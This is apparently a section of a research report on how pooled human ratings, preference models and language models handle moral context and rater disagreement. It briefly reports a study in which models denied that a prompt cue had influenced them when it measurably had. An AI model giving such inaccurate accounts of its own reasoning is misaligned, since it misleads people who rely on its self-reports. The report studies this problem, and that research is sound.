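All three changes moved people and models towards breaking the rule. Closeness had the largest average effect on people and the smallest on models, while most models responded most strongly to consequences. The intervals for people overlap substantially, so the survey doesn't establish that closeness affects people more than consequences do. It is also too small to show precisely how much less the models respond to closeness than people do.

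The difference in dilemmas probably doesn't explain why consequences had the largest effect on the models. The human survey used dilemmas about four rules: do not kill, do not deprive people of freedom, do not break the law, and do your duty. Averaged over the 22 models, consequences still had the largest effect for the first three of these rules. For duty, vivid suffering had a slightly larger effect.

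Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people react intuitively to emotion and relationships, while models respond more to reasons stated in the text. They told survey participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have enlarged the difference. The way they built the variations may have enlarged it too. Replacing the hostages with "your family" barely changes a story's length, but spelling out consequences adds about ten words, all in favour of one of the two options. A model could respond to such a passage as a hint about the desired answer. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since the vivid descriptions were slightly longer still and had a smaller effect on most models.

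Most of the models also had a lower baseline than people. In the original stories, people chose to break the rule 57% of the time, whereas 19 of the 22 models had a median below 50%. Newer models in particular tended to give nearly the same answer every time they saw a given story, so a shift that is small in percentage points might be large in score units.

The main text of the study describes agreement on the original stories and agreement on the shifts as largely unrelated. An appendix more cautiously calls them "partially decoupled" and adds that the two often go together. The data can't show which description is better. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 correlations that the researchers highlight do. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had a correlation with people of 0.43 for closeness and −0.12 for suffering,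 but chance could account for much of that difference.

### A human benchmark that is also pooled

Sauter and Schirmer combined the 132 participants into a single "survey respondent", whose probability of choosing an option is the share of people who chose it. A model that matches this benchmark perfectly has matched an average, in which opposite reactions to closeness would partly cancel out, as they do in a preference model fitted to pooled choices.

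The survey gives some idea of how much pooling shrinks a real context effect. Closeness raised the pooled share from 57% to 69%, a rise of 0.53 in log-odds. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between dilemmas and between participants, the same effect was 0.68, so pooling across both had removed about a fifth of it.

Most of that shrinkage came from mixing different dilemmas, which a preference model doesn't have to do because its input includes the dilemma. The dilemmas' baselines had a standard deviation of 1.25 in log-odds, while participants' general willingness to break rules had a standard deviation of 0.55. By a standard approximation, differences between participants of that size shrink an effect by about 5%, compared with more than half in the invented example of the cautious and bold raters.

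But the 5% is probably too low. Two participants may be equally willing to break rules in general and still disagree about killing a gang leader. Because each participant answered each dilemma only once, the statistical model can't separate such disagreement from inconsistency in a participant's own answers. It also assumes the same context slope for every participant, so it couldn't have detected opposite slopes that partly cancelled out. The participants were also mostly young and European, and may have disagreed less than a more varied group would.

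Sauter and Schirmer found a way to adjust the size of context effects in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, after training. They recorded the model's internal activity for the original and changed versions of many stories, averaged the differences, and added or subtracted the result while the model was answering new stories. Subtracting it removed the context effects, and adding it enlarged them. The adjustment lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers who use this method would still need someone to decide how sensitive to context the model should be.

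### When people disagree

The human average is a reasonable summary when nearly everyone agrees. To see what models do when people are divided, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, from the Reddit forum that Chen, Shin and colleagues used in their experiment on seeing other people's verdicts. They had GPT-4o-mini retell the stories so that models would be less likely to recognise them from their training data. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did.

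Among individual models, the GPT models came closest to the human shares, with an average difference of 25 percentage points. A mixture of answers from several models was slightly closer, at 22 points. The models were close to the human shares where nearly everyone agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 points in the most divided dilemmas.

Much of this pattern would appear in any model that gives the same answer every time. A model that always answers "acceptable" is off by five points when 95% of people agree, and by 45 points when 55% do. When people split evenly, a difference of 34 points corresponds to a model that gives one answer 84% of the time. Policy training can cause this one-sidedness, though the study doesn't test its cause.

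Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories, such as autonomy, honesty and care. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. People mentioned protection 14% more often than the models did, and child welfare 7% more often. Both values bear on how a victim's vulnerability affects judgement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the values a model mentions can differ from those that affect its judgement.

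To bring the models' judgements closer to people's, the researchers tried a prompting method they call dynamic moral profiling. They estimated how often people bring up each value on a given topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. One answer might rest mainly on honesty and the next on family harmony. The average difference from people fell from 22 points to 8, and in the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11.

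On the most divided dilemmas, where 50% to 60% of people give the majority verdict, tossing a coin would also come within about five points of the human split, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. But a coin would do very badly where people agree, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the overall improvement. Users who see only one answer may not notice much difference. When the researchers merged several value profiles into a single reply, 100 participants preferred it to the ordinary reply in 51.6% of comparisons.

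None of these dilemmas came in matched versions, so the study doesn't show whether the models respond to a changed fact as people do. It does show that a test on clear cases would be misleading, because a model can reproduce nearly every verdict that people share and still misrepresent the cases where people most need advice.

### Fixed priorities in kidney decisions

Choices about who gets a donated kidney come closer to testing context, because researchers can vary the facts about each patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same choices that people had faced in three earlier studies, including the one by Boerstler's group on whether people give stable answers.

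In one set of choices, each patient was either 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. All the models agreed with people about the two patients with the strongest claims and the two with the weakest.

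The models also combined the facts differently from people. People usually favoured the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who drank less. When a model has a fixed order of priorities like this, changing a patient's health doesn't change any choice that the first priority already decides. A test in which only one fact differs between the patients would miss this difference, since the models mostly shared people's views about age and drinking taken separately.

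The models chose the same patient as people did when nearly everyone agreed, but in several choices that divided people, most models favoured the patient that the majority of people did not. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to how long the patient had waited. In their choices, a patient's dependent children also often did not outweigh a record of serious crimes.

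The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In another set of 14 choices, people departed from the majority's choice 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the eight models tested. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but most models almost never did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

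### Training on pooled choices

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open language models to imitate human decisions. They didn't use reinforcement learning, but the training was close to this report's central case because the data pooled choices from 132 people and the input described only the two patients. Each person had made 40 choices. The researchers trained the models on the first 30 and tested them on the other ten.

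| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% |

Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did. Training on a small amount of data brought them much closer to the human rate and similarly changed how they weighed dependants. So pooled choices can teach a model how people on average respond to these facts.

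Dickerson and colleagues see the remaining errors as a sign that the models can't learn people's more subtle preferences. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because when two people disagree, a model that doesn't know who is choosing can't be right about both. A simple decision tree trained only on these choices reached 77.6% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 76.6%. These two methods and the language models are very different but were about equally accurate, which suggests a limit in the data as much as in the language models. Comparing their accuracy with and without information about who was choosing would show how much of the error comes from pooling.

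The same problem affects the results on indecision. After training, the models sometimes chose to flip a coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The researchers conclude that the models haven't learned when indecision is appropriate. But if people flipped a coin a quarter of the time, whichever patients they saw, a model that flipped at exactly the same rate would still make 75% of its coin flips where the person had picked a patient, and miss 75% of the person's flips. To tell whether a model is indecisive about the right cases, researchers would need to compare how often the model and a group of people flip the coin for the same pair of patients.

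### Responses to cues that shouldn't matter

A model that changes its answer when a story mentions a child may be responding to the child's vulnerability, or may just be easy to influence. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers change when a prompt contains pressure but no new facts about the people involved. They tested five model families on three sets of questions: choices about which group of people to save, questions that test for social stereotypes, and everyday dilemmas.

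They added a short cue to each question, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one of the groups. Other cues mentioned a survey or a vague rumour about what people prefer, or gave examples of earlier choices. Each cue came in two versions that pushed in opposite directions. On average, a cue changed the rate at which a model chose an option by 15.0 percentage points for the choices about saving people, 17.7 for the stereotype questions and 12.3 for the everyday dilemmas. Asking the same question again without a cue changed the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

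These shifts are at least as large as most of those that Sauter and Schirmer found for consequences, suffering and closeness. The two studies used different models and questions, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a context test needs a control. If adding "the attacker has a knife" moves a model by ten points, and adding "I'd be happy if you told me to call for help" moves it by fifteen, the first result is weak evidence that the model is responding to the danger. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't check whether morally irrelevant changes had similar effects. They also note that their short stories don't test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts from a messier account, as it would have to when advising a real bystander.

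Training on ratings might make models more susceptible to such cues, if raters reward responses that agree with them. Blandfort and colleagues didn't compare models before and after this training, so their results can't confirm this. They did compare models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which tended to weaken the effect of emotional appeals and users' stated preferences but strengthen the effect of examples.

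Testing cues in both directions revealed effects that testing only one would have missed. Where a model had seemed neutral between two groups, it was significantly easier to push towards one than the other in roughly 40% of cases, both in the choices about saving people and in the stereotype questions. Some statistically significant effects went against the cue: 17.7% in the choices about saving people, 10.5% in the stereotype questions and almost none in the everyday dilemmas. When GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, most of its significant effects went against the cue. A test of the street example should therefore include both a version in which the attacker has a knife and one in which his hands are visibly empty, because the effect of one can't be inferred from the other.

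The researchers also asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them, and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the trials from cases where a cue had backfired, the model's answer correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may be correct, because a cue that shifts a model's choices by 15 points leaves most of them unchanged. But the cue had demonstrably changed the overall pattern in these cases, so asking a model whether the knife affected its advice can't replace comparing its advice with and without the knife.

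## Models that represent context or disagreement explicitly

An ordinary preference model gives each response one score, so it can't record that raters disagreed, or that they disagreed because they imagined different situations. Researchers have tried to keep this information by letting the score vary, modelling situations separately, or fitting different models to different people.

### A range of scores for each response

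After proving that pooled comparisons lead to a Borda ranking, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method called distributional preference learning. It uses the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary preference model but gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the score as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The predicted chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is

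P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If a's mean is two points higher than b's, the model predicts that raters will choose a 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 68% of the time when both are 3. The loss for each recorded choice is −log of the probability that the model gave to that choice. A second version assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of scores, so it can represent a response that some raters value at 10 and others at 0.

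The model infers the spread from how often a response beats different alternatives. In the artificial data the researchers had used to test the Borda prediction, an option that was equally likely to be worth a lot or nothing won about half its comparisons with fixed-value options, whether those options were good or bad, whereas a middling option with a fixed value beat all the worse ones and lost to all the better ones. The method correctly gave a wide spread only to the options whose value varied.

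Chatbot data gives the model less information, because raters often compare only two responses to a prompt. If they split evenly, the model can fit their choices by giving both responses the same mean score, whatever the spread of scores around it. It then can't distinguish raters who are all unsure from two groups with opposite views, except by drawing on similar prompts.

To measure how much hidden context there is in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

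r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

A value of 1 means the responses explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean hidden context explains more of it. The researchers tested this in 2023 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which they had also used to show the effect of hiding the raters' instructions.

| Training data | r² with a mean and variance | r² with a list of scores |
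|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the instruction | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of the method gave a lower r² when the data mixed the two instructions. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other, so no single r² threshold can identify mixed data in both versions. The r² may also depend on a constant for each prompt that comparisons don't determine. If r² is calculated across several prompts, changing one prompt's constant changes the variance of the means.

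Developers can use the spread to make a policy more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the score that each had only a 1% chance of falling below, rather than by their mean scores. In the version that predicts a normal distribution with a mean and variance, this score is μ − 2.33σ, so a response loses points when raters seem to disagree about it. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, this ranking reduced how often the version with a list of scores favoured the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its agreement with raters about helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The version with a mean and variance improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its agreement about helpfulness fell by two percentage points. When responses were ranked by mean scores, both versions favoured the harmful response more often than the ordinary combined model, which did so 25.1% of the time, so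 the benefit came from penalising disagreement rather than from modelling it. These results are for preference models from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

This kind of caution would change the advice in the street example. Stepping in was worth nothing if the stranger was an adult, as was walking away if the stranger was a child. A developer who knew these values and wanted to avoid the worst outcomes would recommend calling for help, which is always worth at least 1. But its average value is only 1.4, compared with 4.0 for stepping in.

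The fitted means may not recover those averages, because the impossibility result for anonymous comparisons applies to this method too. In the version that uses normal distributions, the response that most raters prefer always has the higher predicted mean. A model that fits the street data therefore gives walking away a higher mean than stepping in, just as an ordinary preference model does.

A wide spread in ratings also does not show why the raters differed. They may have pictured strangers of different ages, or all pictured a child and disagreed about how much danger a bystander should accept. Some may have considered what is right and others what they would do. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers knew the instructions were missing because they had removed them. A developer with an ordinary dataset would have to guess at a missing fact, add it to the prompts, collect new ratings and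 see whether the spread shrinks. If stating the stranger's age makes the raters agree, age was the cause. If they still disagree, the developer needs to know more about the raters or how they understood the question.

### Grouping situations by how people judge them

In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues introduced COMETH, a system that learns which features of a story go with blame or support for an act. They wrote 300 short stories about six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, each judged 50 stories, saying whether they blamed the person in the story, supported them or felt neutral. About 17 people judged each story.

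COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each story to its main act, then groups stories with similar acts. Within each act, it groups stories again by how people's judgements split. It compares a story's split, P, with the average split of an existing group, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(j) × log(P(j)/Q(j)),

where the sum runs over the three judgements j. If the divergence from the closest group is below 0.12, the story joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one, and the system merges groups that become nearly identical. Morlat and colleagues call these groups moral contexts.

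COMETH has to match a new story to a context before anyone has judged it. A language model lists short factual features for each context and marks which ones each story has. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, calculates how well a story matches each context, and predicts the most common judgement in the best match. For example, in stories about euthanasia, a feature about explicit consent indicated a context in which people mostly supported the act.

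In one story, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH assigned the story to a context with average shares of 59%, 33% and 8%. The divergence between the two splits is about 0.06, well within the limit.

The language model marked the story as having a rural barn, a late hour and an armed attacker, among other features. From these, COMETH calculated how well the story matched each of five contexts, giving scores of 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69. These scores convert to probabilities of 38%, 21%, 10%, 28% and 3%. The first context was the right one, so COMETH correctly predicted that most people would support the farmer, though it was far from certain about the context.

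The mention of an armed attacker is puzzling because only the farmer has a weapon in the story. If it refers to the stranger, the language model added a fact that would help excuse the shooting. Raters may also fill gaps in a prompt, but their assumptions usually stay hidden. COMETH's features are written in plain words, so someone checking the prediction can at least spot such a mistake.

On average, COMETH's predictions matched the most common human judgement for about 60% of stories, compared with about 30% when Morlat and colleagues simply asked language models for a judgement. With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%. Part of the gap arose because Llama 8B often failed to answer in the required format. The largest model, Qwen 80B, scored between 44% and 46% on its own. COMETH had also learned from the survey, unlike the prompted models. The comparison therefore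 doesn't show that COMETH would do better than a preference model trained on the same judgements.

A separate test on 50 stories about stealing did compare trained methods. COMETH's way of weighting features identified a story's context 82% of the time, compared with 40% to 54% for three standard classifiers. The test measured whether the methods could recover COMETH's own groups, so the result bears more on the system's design than on how useful it is for predicting people's judgements.

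Its groups may also be less stable than they look. Morlat and colleagues chose the limit of 0.12 using artificial splits, each based on 1,000 judgements, but only about 17 people judged each real story. By a standard approximation, about one story in eight would exceed the limit by chance, even if its underlying split matched its context. Stories with the same split can also differ in what divides people. For example, half of the raters may blame one doctor because the patient never consented, and half may blame another because the patient could have recovered.

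Scoring predictions by the most common judgement hides disagreement, as Morlat and colleagues acknowledge. "Support" counts as correct for the farmer although about two in five participants didn't support him, and it would get the same score if everyone had. COMETH stores the full distribution of judgements for each context, so it could report that distribution. But it doesn't store who gave which judgement, and it can't learn from a fact the story leaves out.

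### Rules and reasons for breaking them

COMETH's features are after-the-fact guesses about why people judged as they did. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) instead asked people to assess an act's consequences as well as its acceptability. They studied the rule against cutting in line. They kept answers from 301 participants, who each read about a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Across the three places, there were 25 reasons for cutting in. For example, a customer might want a clean spoon, or need sugar urgently because of diabetes.

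Participants said whether each person could cut in. They also rated, from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off cutting in would make the line as a whole, the people at its front, middle and back, and the person doing it. They then answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. This question reflects universalisation, a form of moral reasoning in which an act is acceptable only if everybody could be free to do it.

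People's verdicts on cutting in varied by degrees with the reason for doing it. A rule such as "you may cut in unless you want the main service", which would forbid ordering a sandwich but allow asking for a spoon, couldn't explain this pattern. The rating for everybody doing the same correlated more strongly with the verdicts than any other rating did.

Awad and colleagues used these answers to extend the conditional preference network, a kind of graph that records statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat". Their version has three layers, which contain facts about the scenario (such as the place and the reason for cutting in), a person's estimates of the consequences, and the verdict. Arrows show what depends on what. A path through the estimates represents deliberation, while an arrow straight from a fact to the verdict represents quickly applying a rule.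 In their example, John never lets anyone cut in at an airport, but elsewhere he lets people in if he isn't running late.

The researchers drew an arrow wherever a statistical test found that one layer affected another. Verdicts about the airport differed from those about the other two places, so the graph has a direct arrow from place to verdict. That arrow may partly reflect the reasons for cutting in, since these also differed between places. The arrows from estimates to verdicts are also uncertain, because people may think that cutting in is acceptable because it does little harm, or may play down the harm because they have already decided to allow it. Half the participants gave their verdicts before their estimates and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, but this doesn't settle whether the estimates cause the verdicts or the verdicts cause the estimates.

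The middle layer is useful because it can show what raters disagree about. In the street example, a developer could ask raters how likely the bystander is to be hurt, how likely the child is to be hurt if nobody steps in, and which response is best. Two raters might both think that a one-in-ten chance of injury is worth taking to protect a child, yet disagree about whether a knife makes the chance higher than that. A preference model trained only on their choices would learn that they respond differently to the knife, but not that they accept the same risk. Similarly, liberals and conservatives seem to respond to vulnerability in the same way but disagree about who is vulnerable.

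A published version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and Loreggia, 2024), reports that the approach captured participants' judgements more accurately than standard machine learning methods. This comparison is a stronger test than COMETH's comparison with prompted chatbots. But a chatbot would face a harder task, because it would have to estimate the consequences itself instead of asking the person whose verdict it was predicting.

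The graph also records only which verdict someone prefers, not how strongly. It doesn't rank verdicts from different scenarios against each other. A developer who wanted to know how much a knife changes people's verdicts would still need numerical scores or the shares of people who chose each response.

### Collecting values instead of verdicts

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a moral graph by asking a representative sample of 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question, instead of asking them to compare responses. Each participant chose one of three questions: one from a Christian girl about an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or one about the weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021.

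GPT-4 interviewed each participant and turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making a choice. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what had mattered to them then. The card might include helping the girl considering an abortion to find people with more life experience, or encouraging her to make her own decision. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

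Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one card's values to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than a second in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. Where most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one and labelled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.

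The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the best card for each context. A card scores well if many arrows lead to it, and arrows from high-scoring cards count for more. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations, instead of holding a vote.

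They suggest that this can bring out expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the card they produced most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this card rose in the PageRank ranking, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is only one card on one topic, and the fact that other people endorsed it doesn't show that it was wiser.

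About 89% of participants said they felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their card had ended up in a fair position. But the stories may have influenced their judgements, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to present each change of values as a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers could measure this influence by showing some people the same two cards in reverse order. Each participant judged only three stories, so the arrows received at most 15 answers each on average.

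When participants chose which cards were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for it 38.2% of the time they saw them, and cards written for another question 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are so general that they don't separate advice about abortion from advice about homework. Participants saw only cards similar to their own, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

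The moral graph adds the missing context by labelling each arrow, but a language model writes those labels. If it labels both a shouting match and a knife attack "advising someone in danger", the same card will apply to both. The graph is also designed to resolve disagreement rather than record it. An arrow needs only a majority, and the researchers left out the roughly 4% of cases where values remained in conflict. For these, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

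Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work. One option they describe is to look up the best card for each context and have people or a language model rate how well responses follow it. An ordinary preference model could then learn from those ratings. They also note that the best values for a person giving advice may not be the best for a chatbot. A friend who knows the bystander can more confidently encourage her to step in than a chatbot that has read two sentences about her.

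### Models for communities

Some methods weight considerations differently for different audiences. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit communities to learn what different groups value in a comment. The model uses 19 attributes, of which nine concern style and manner (such as formality, humour and empathy) and ten are basic human values (such as security, tradition and benevolence).

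The researchers had a large language model rewrite each comment with more or less empathy, keeping everything else the same. They then trained a small model to tell which version had more empathy, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and repeated this for every other attribute. The preference model combines the outputs of these small models with the text of the comment and learns how much weight to give each attribute in a given community. During training, the researchers gradually hid the attribute information so that the finished model could work without the small ones.

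The researchers trained PrefPalette on pairs of comments and tested whether it could predict which comment had received more net votes. Across 45 communities, they report that it beat GPT-4o by 46.6% in average accuracy. This is presumably a relative gain, because a gain of 46.6 percentage points would require GPT-4o to be close to guessing and PrefPalette to be almost perfect. GPT-4o hadn't been trained on the votes, but PrefPalette also did better than baselines that had been. Its weights were easy to interpret and indicated that scholarly communities favoured long comments and support groups favoured empathy.

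Reddit votes aren't moral ratings, and people often vote after seeing how others have voted. A rewrite meant to add empathy may also add length or change the advice, a problem psychologists face too when they edit dilemmas. Still, developers could adapt the method to moral context by rewriting a story to raise the danger or make the victim more vulnerable. A community's weights would then show how strongly its members respond to each fact on average.

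Identifying each rater's community recovers only part of the information lost by pooling. If a community contains both cautious and bold people, averaging their ratings still produces a shallower slope than the one they share. Identifying the community also doesn't help with facts missing from the prompt, except where its members tend to make the same assumptions.

### Models for individual raters

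A model can also take the rater as an input, so that the score r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, u), where u represents the person. For instance, u might be a written profile, answers to a questionnaire, or a list of numbers that the model learns from the person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues used this kind of input when they gave their preference model the profiles of invented users.

Such a model could undo the shrinkage that pooling causes. In the earlier example, if it were given each rater's group (cautious or bold), it could learn the two groups' shared slope of 2 instead of the pooled 0.90.

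However, learning one person's slope takes many ratings. Suppose a rater chooses to step in 27% of the time when the stranger is an adult and 73% of the time when the stranger is a child, which is a slope of two points in log-odds. If she makes ten comparisons of each kind, the standard error of her estimated slope is about one point, so the estimate could easily be one or three. Reducing the error to a quarter of a point would take about 160 comparisons of each kind, and these would measure only how she responds to the stranger's age.

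Statisticians usually handle this by combining each person's estimate with the average for everyone. If slopes vary between people with a standard deviation of one point, then after ten comparisons of each kind the best estimate of a person's slope is halfway between their own result and the average. Their own result gets more weight as they make more choices. Combining the estimates reduces large errors but makes unusual people look more typical than they are, especially if they have given few ratings.

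Models of individual people assume that each person judges consistently over time, but many participants in the kidney studies did not. A model steered to match someone's earlier answers may reproduce a view that person no longer holds.

A model that takes the rater as an input still lacks any facts missing from the prompts. If the prompts never give the stranger's age, a rater who usually pictures children may often recommend stepping in. The model may learn that she favours stepping in without learning that her choice depends on age. It would then give a user like her the same advice about an adult. To represent both context and disagreement, a dataset has to record who made each choice and what that person knew about the situation.

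### The cost of keeping more information

Recording every combination of facts quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 versions of a story. When raters are evenly divided, a developer needs 100 of them to estimate their split with a standard error of five percentage points. Covering every version would therefore take more than 100,000 judgements for one pair of responses, and comparing groups of raters would take even more. COMETH reduces the number of judgements needed by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results. But this can miss interactions between features, such as a knife mattering less when the victim is a child.

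Asking people for reasons makes each judgement take more work to collect. Participants in the study of cutting in line gave seven ratings alongside each verdict. A typical participant in the moral graph spent 15 minutes on it, and the interviews used about 35,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) per person. A company could collect many simple comparisons with the same effort, but no number of them would reveal what raters had assumed.

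Individual data also reveals a lot about the people who provide it. Americans' ratings of the vulnerability of immigrants or police officers reveal something about their politics, even if nobody asks how they vote. A list of numbers learned from someone's moral choices could too. Klingefjord and colleagues present it as an advantage that anyone auditing the moral graph can trace a winning value back to what individual participants said, but some of those participants had told the chatbot about their own abortions. Developers could publish the cards and withhold the conversations, but outsiders would then be less able to check that the cards reflect what people said.

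Once a developer has a model of each person, someone has to decide whose to use. If a user asks how much danger she should accept, her own attitude to risk is an obvious guide. But the child in the street will bear some of the consequences of the advice, and may disagree with it. A chatbot that relied only on a cautious user's model might tell her to walk away without even calling for help. Developers could use her model to advise her on how much risk to take, and a shared standard to determine what she owes the child.

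That shared standard would still have to combine the views of people who disagree. In the earlier example, 60% of raters have a slope of 0.5 and 40% have a slope of −2, so a model of each rater would show that most of them think a child's presence favours stepping in. But the average slope is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, which favours walking away, so developers would have to choose whether to follow the majority or the average.
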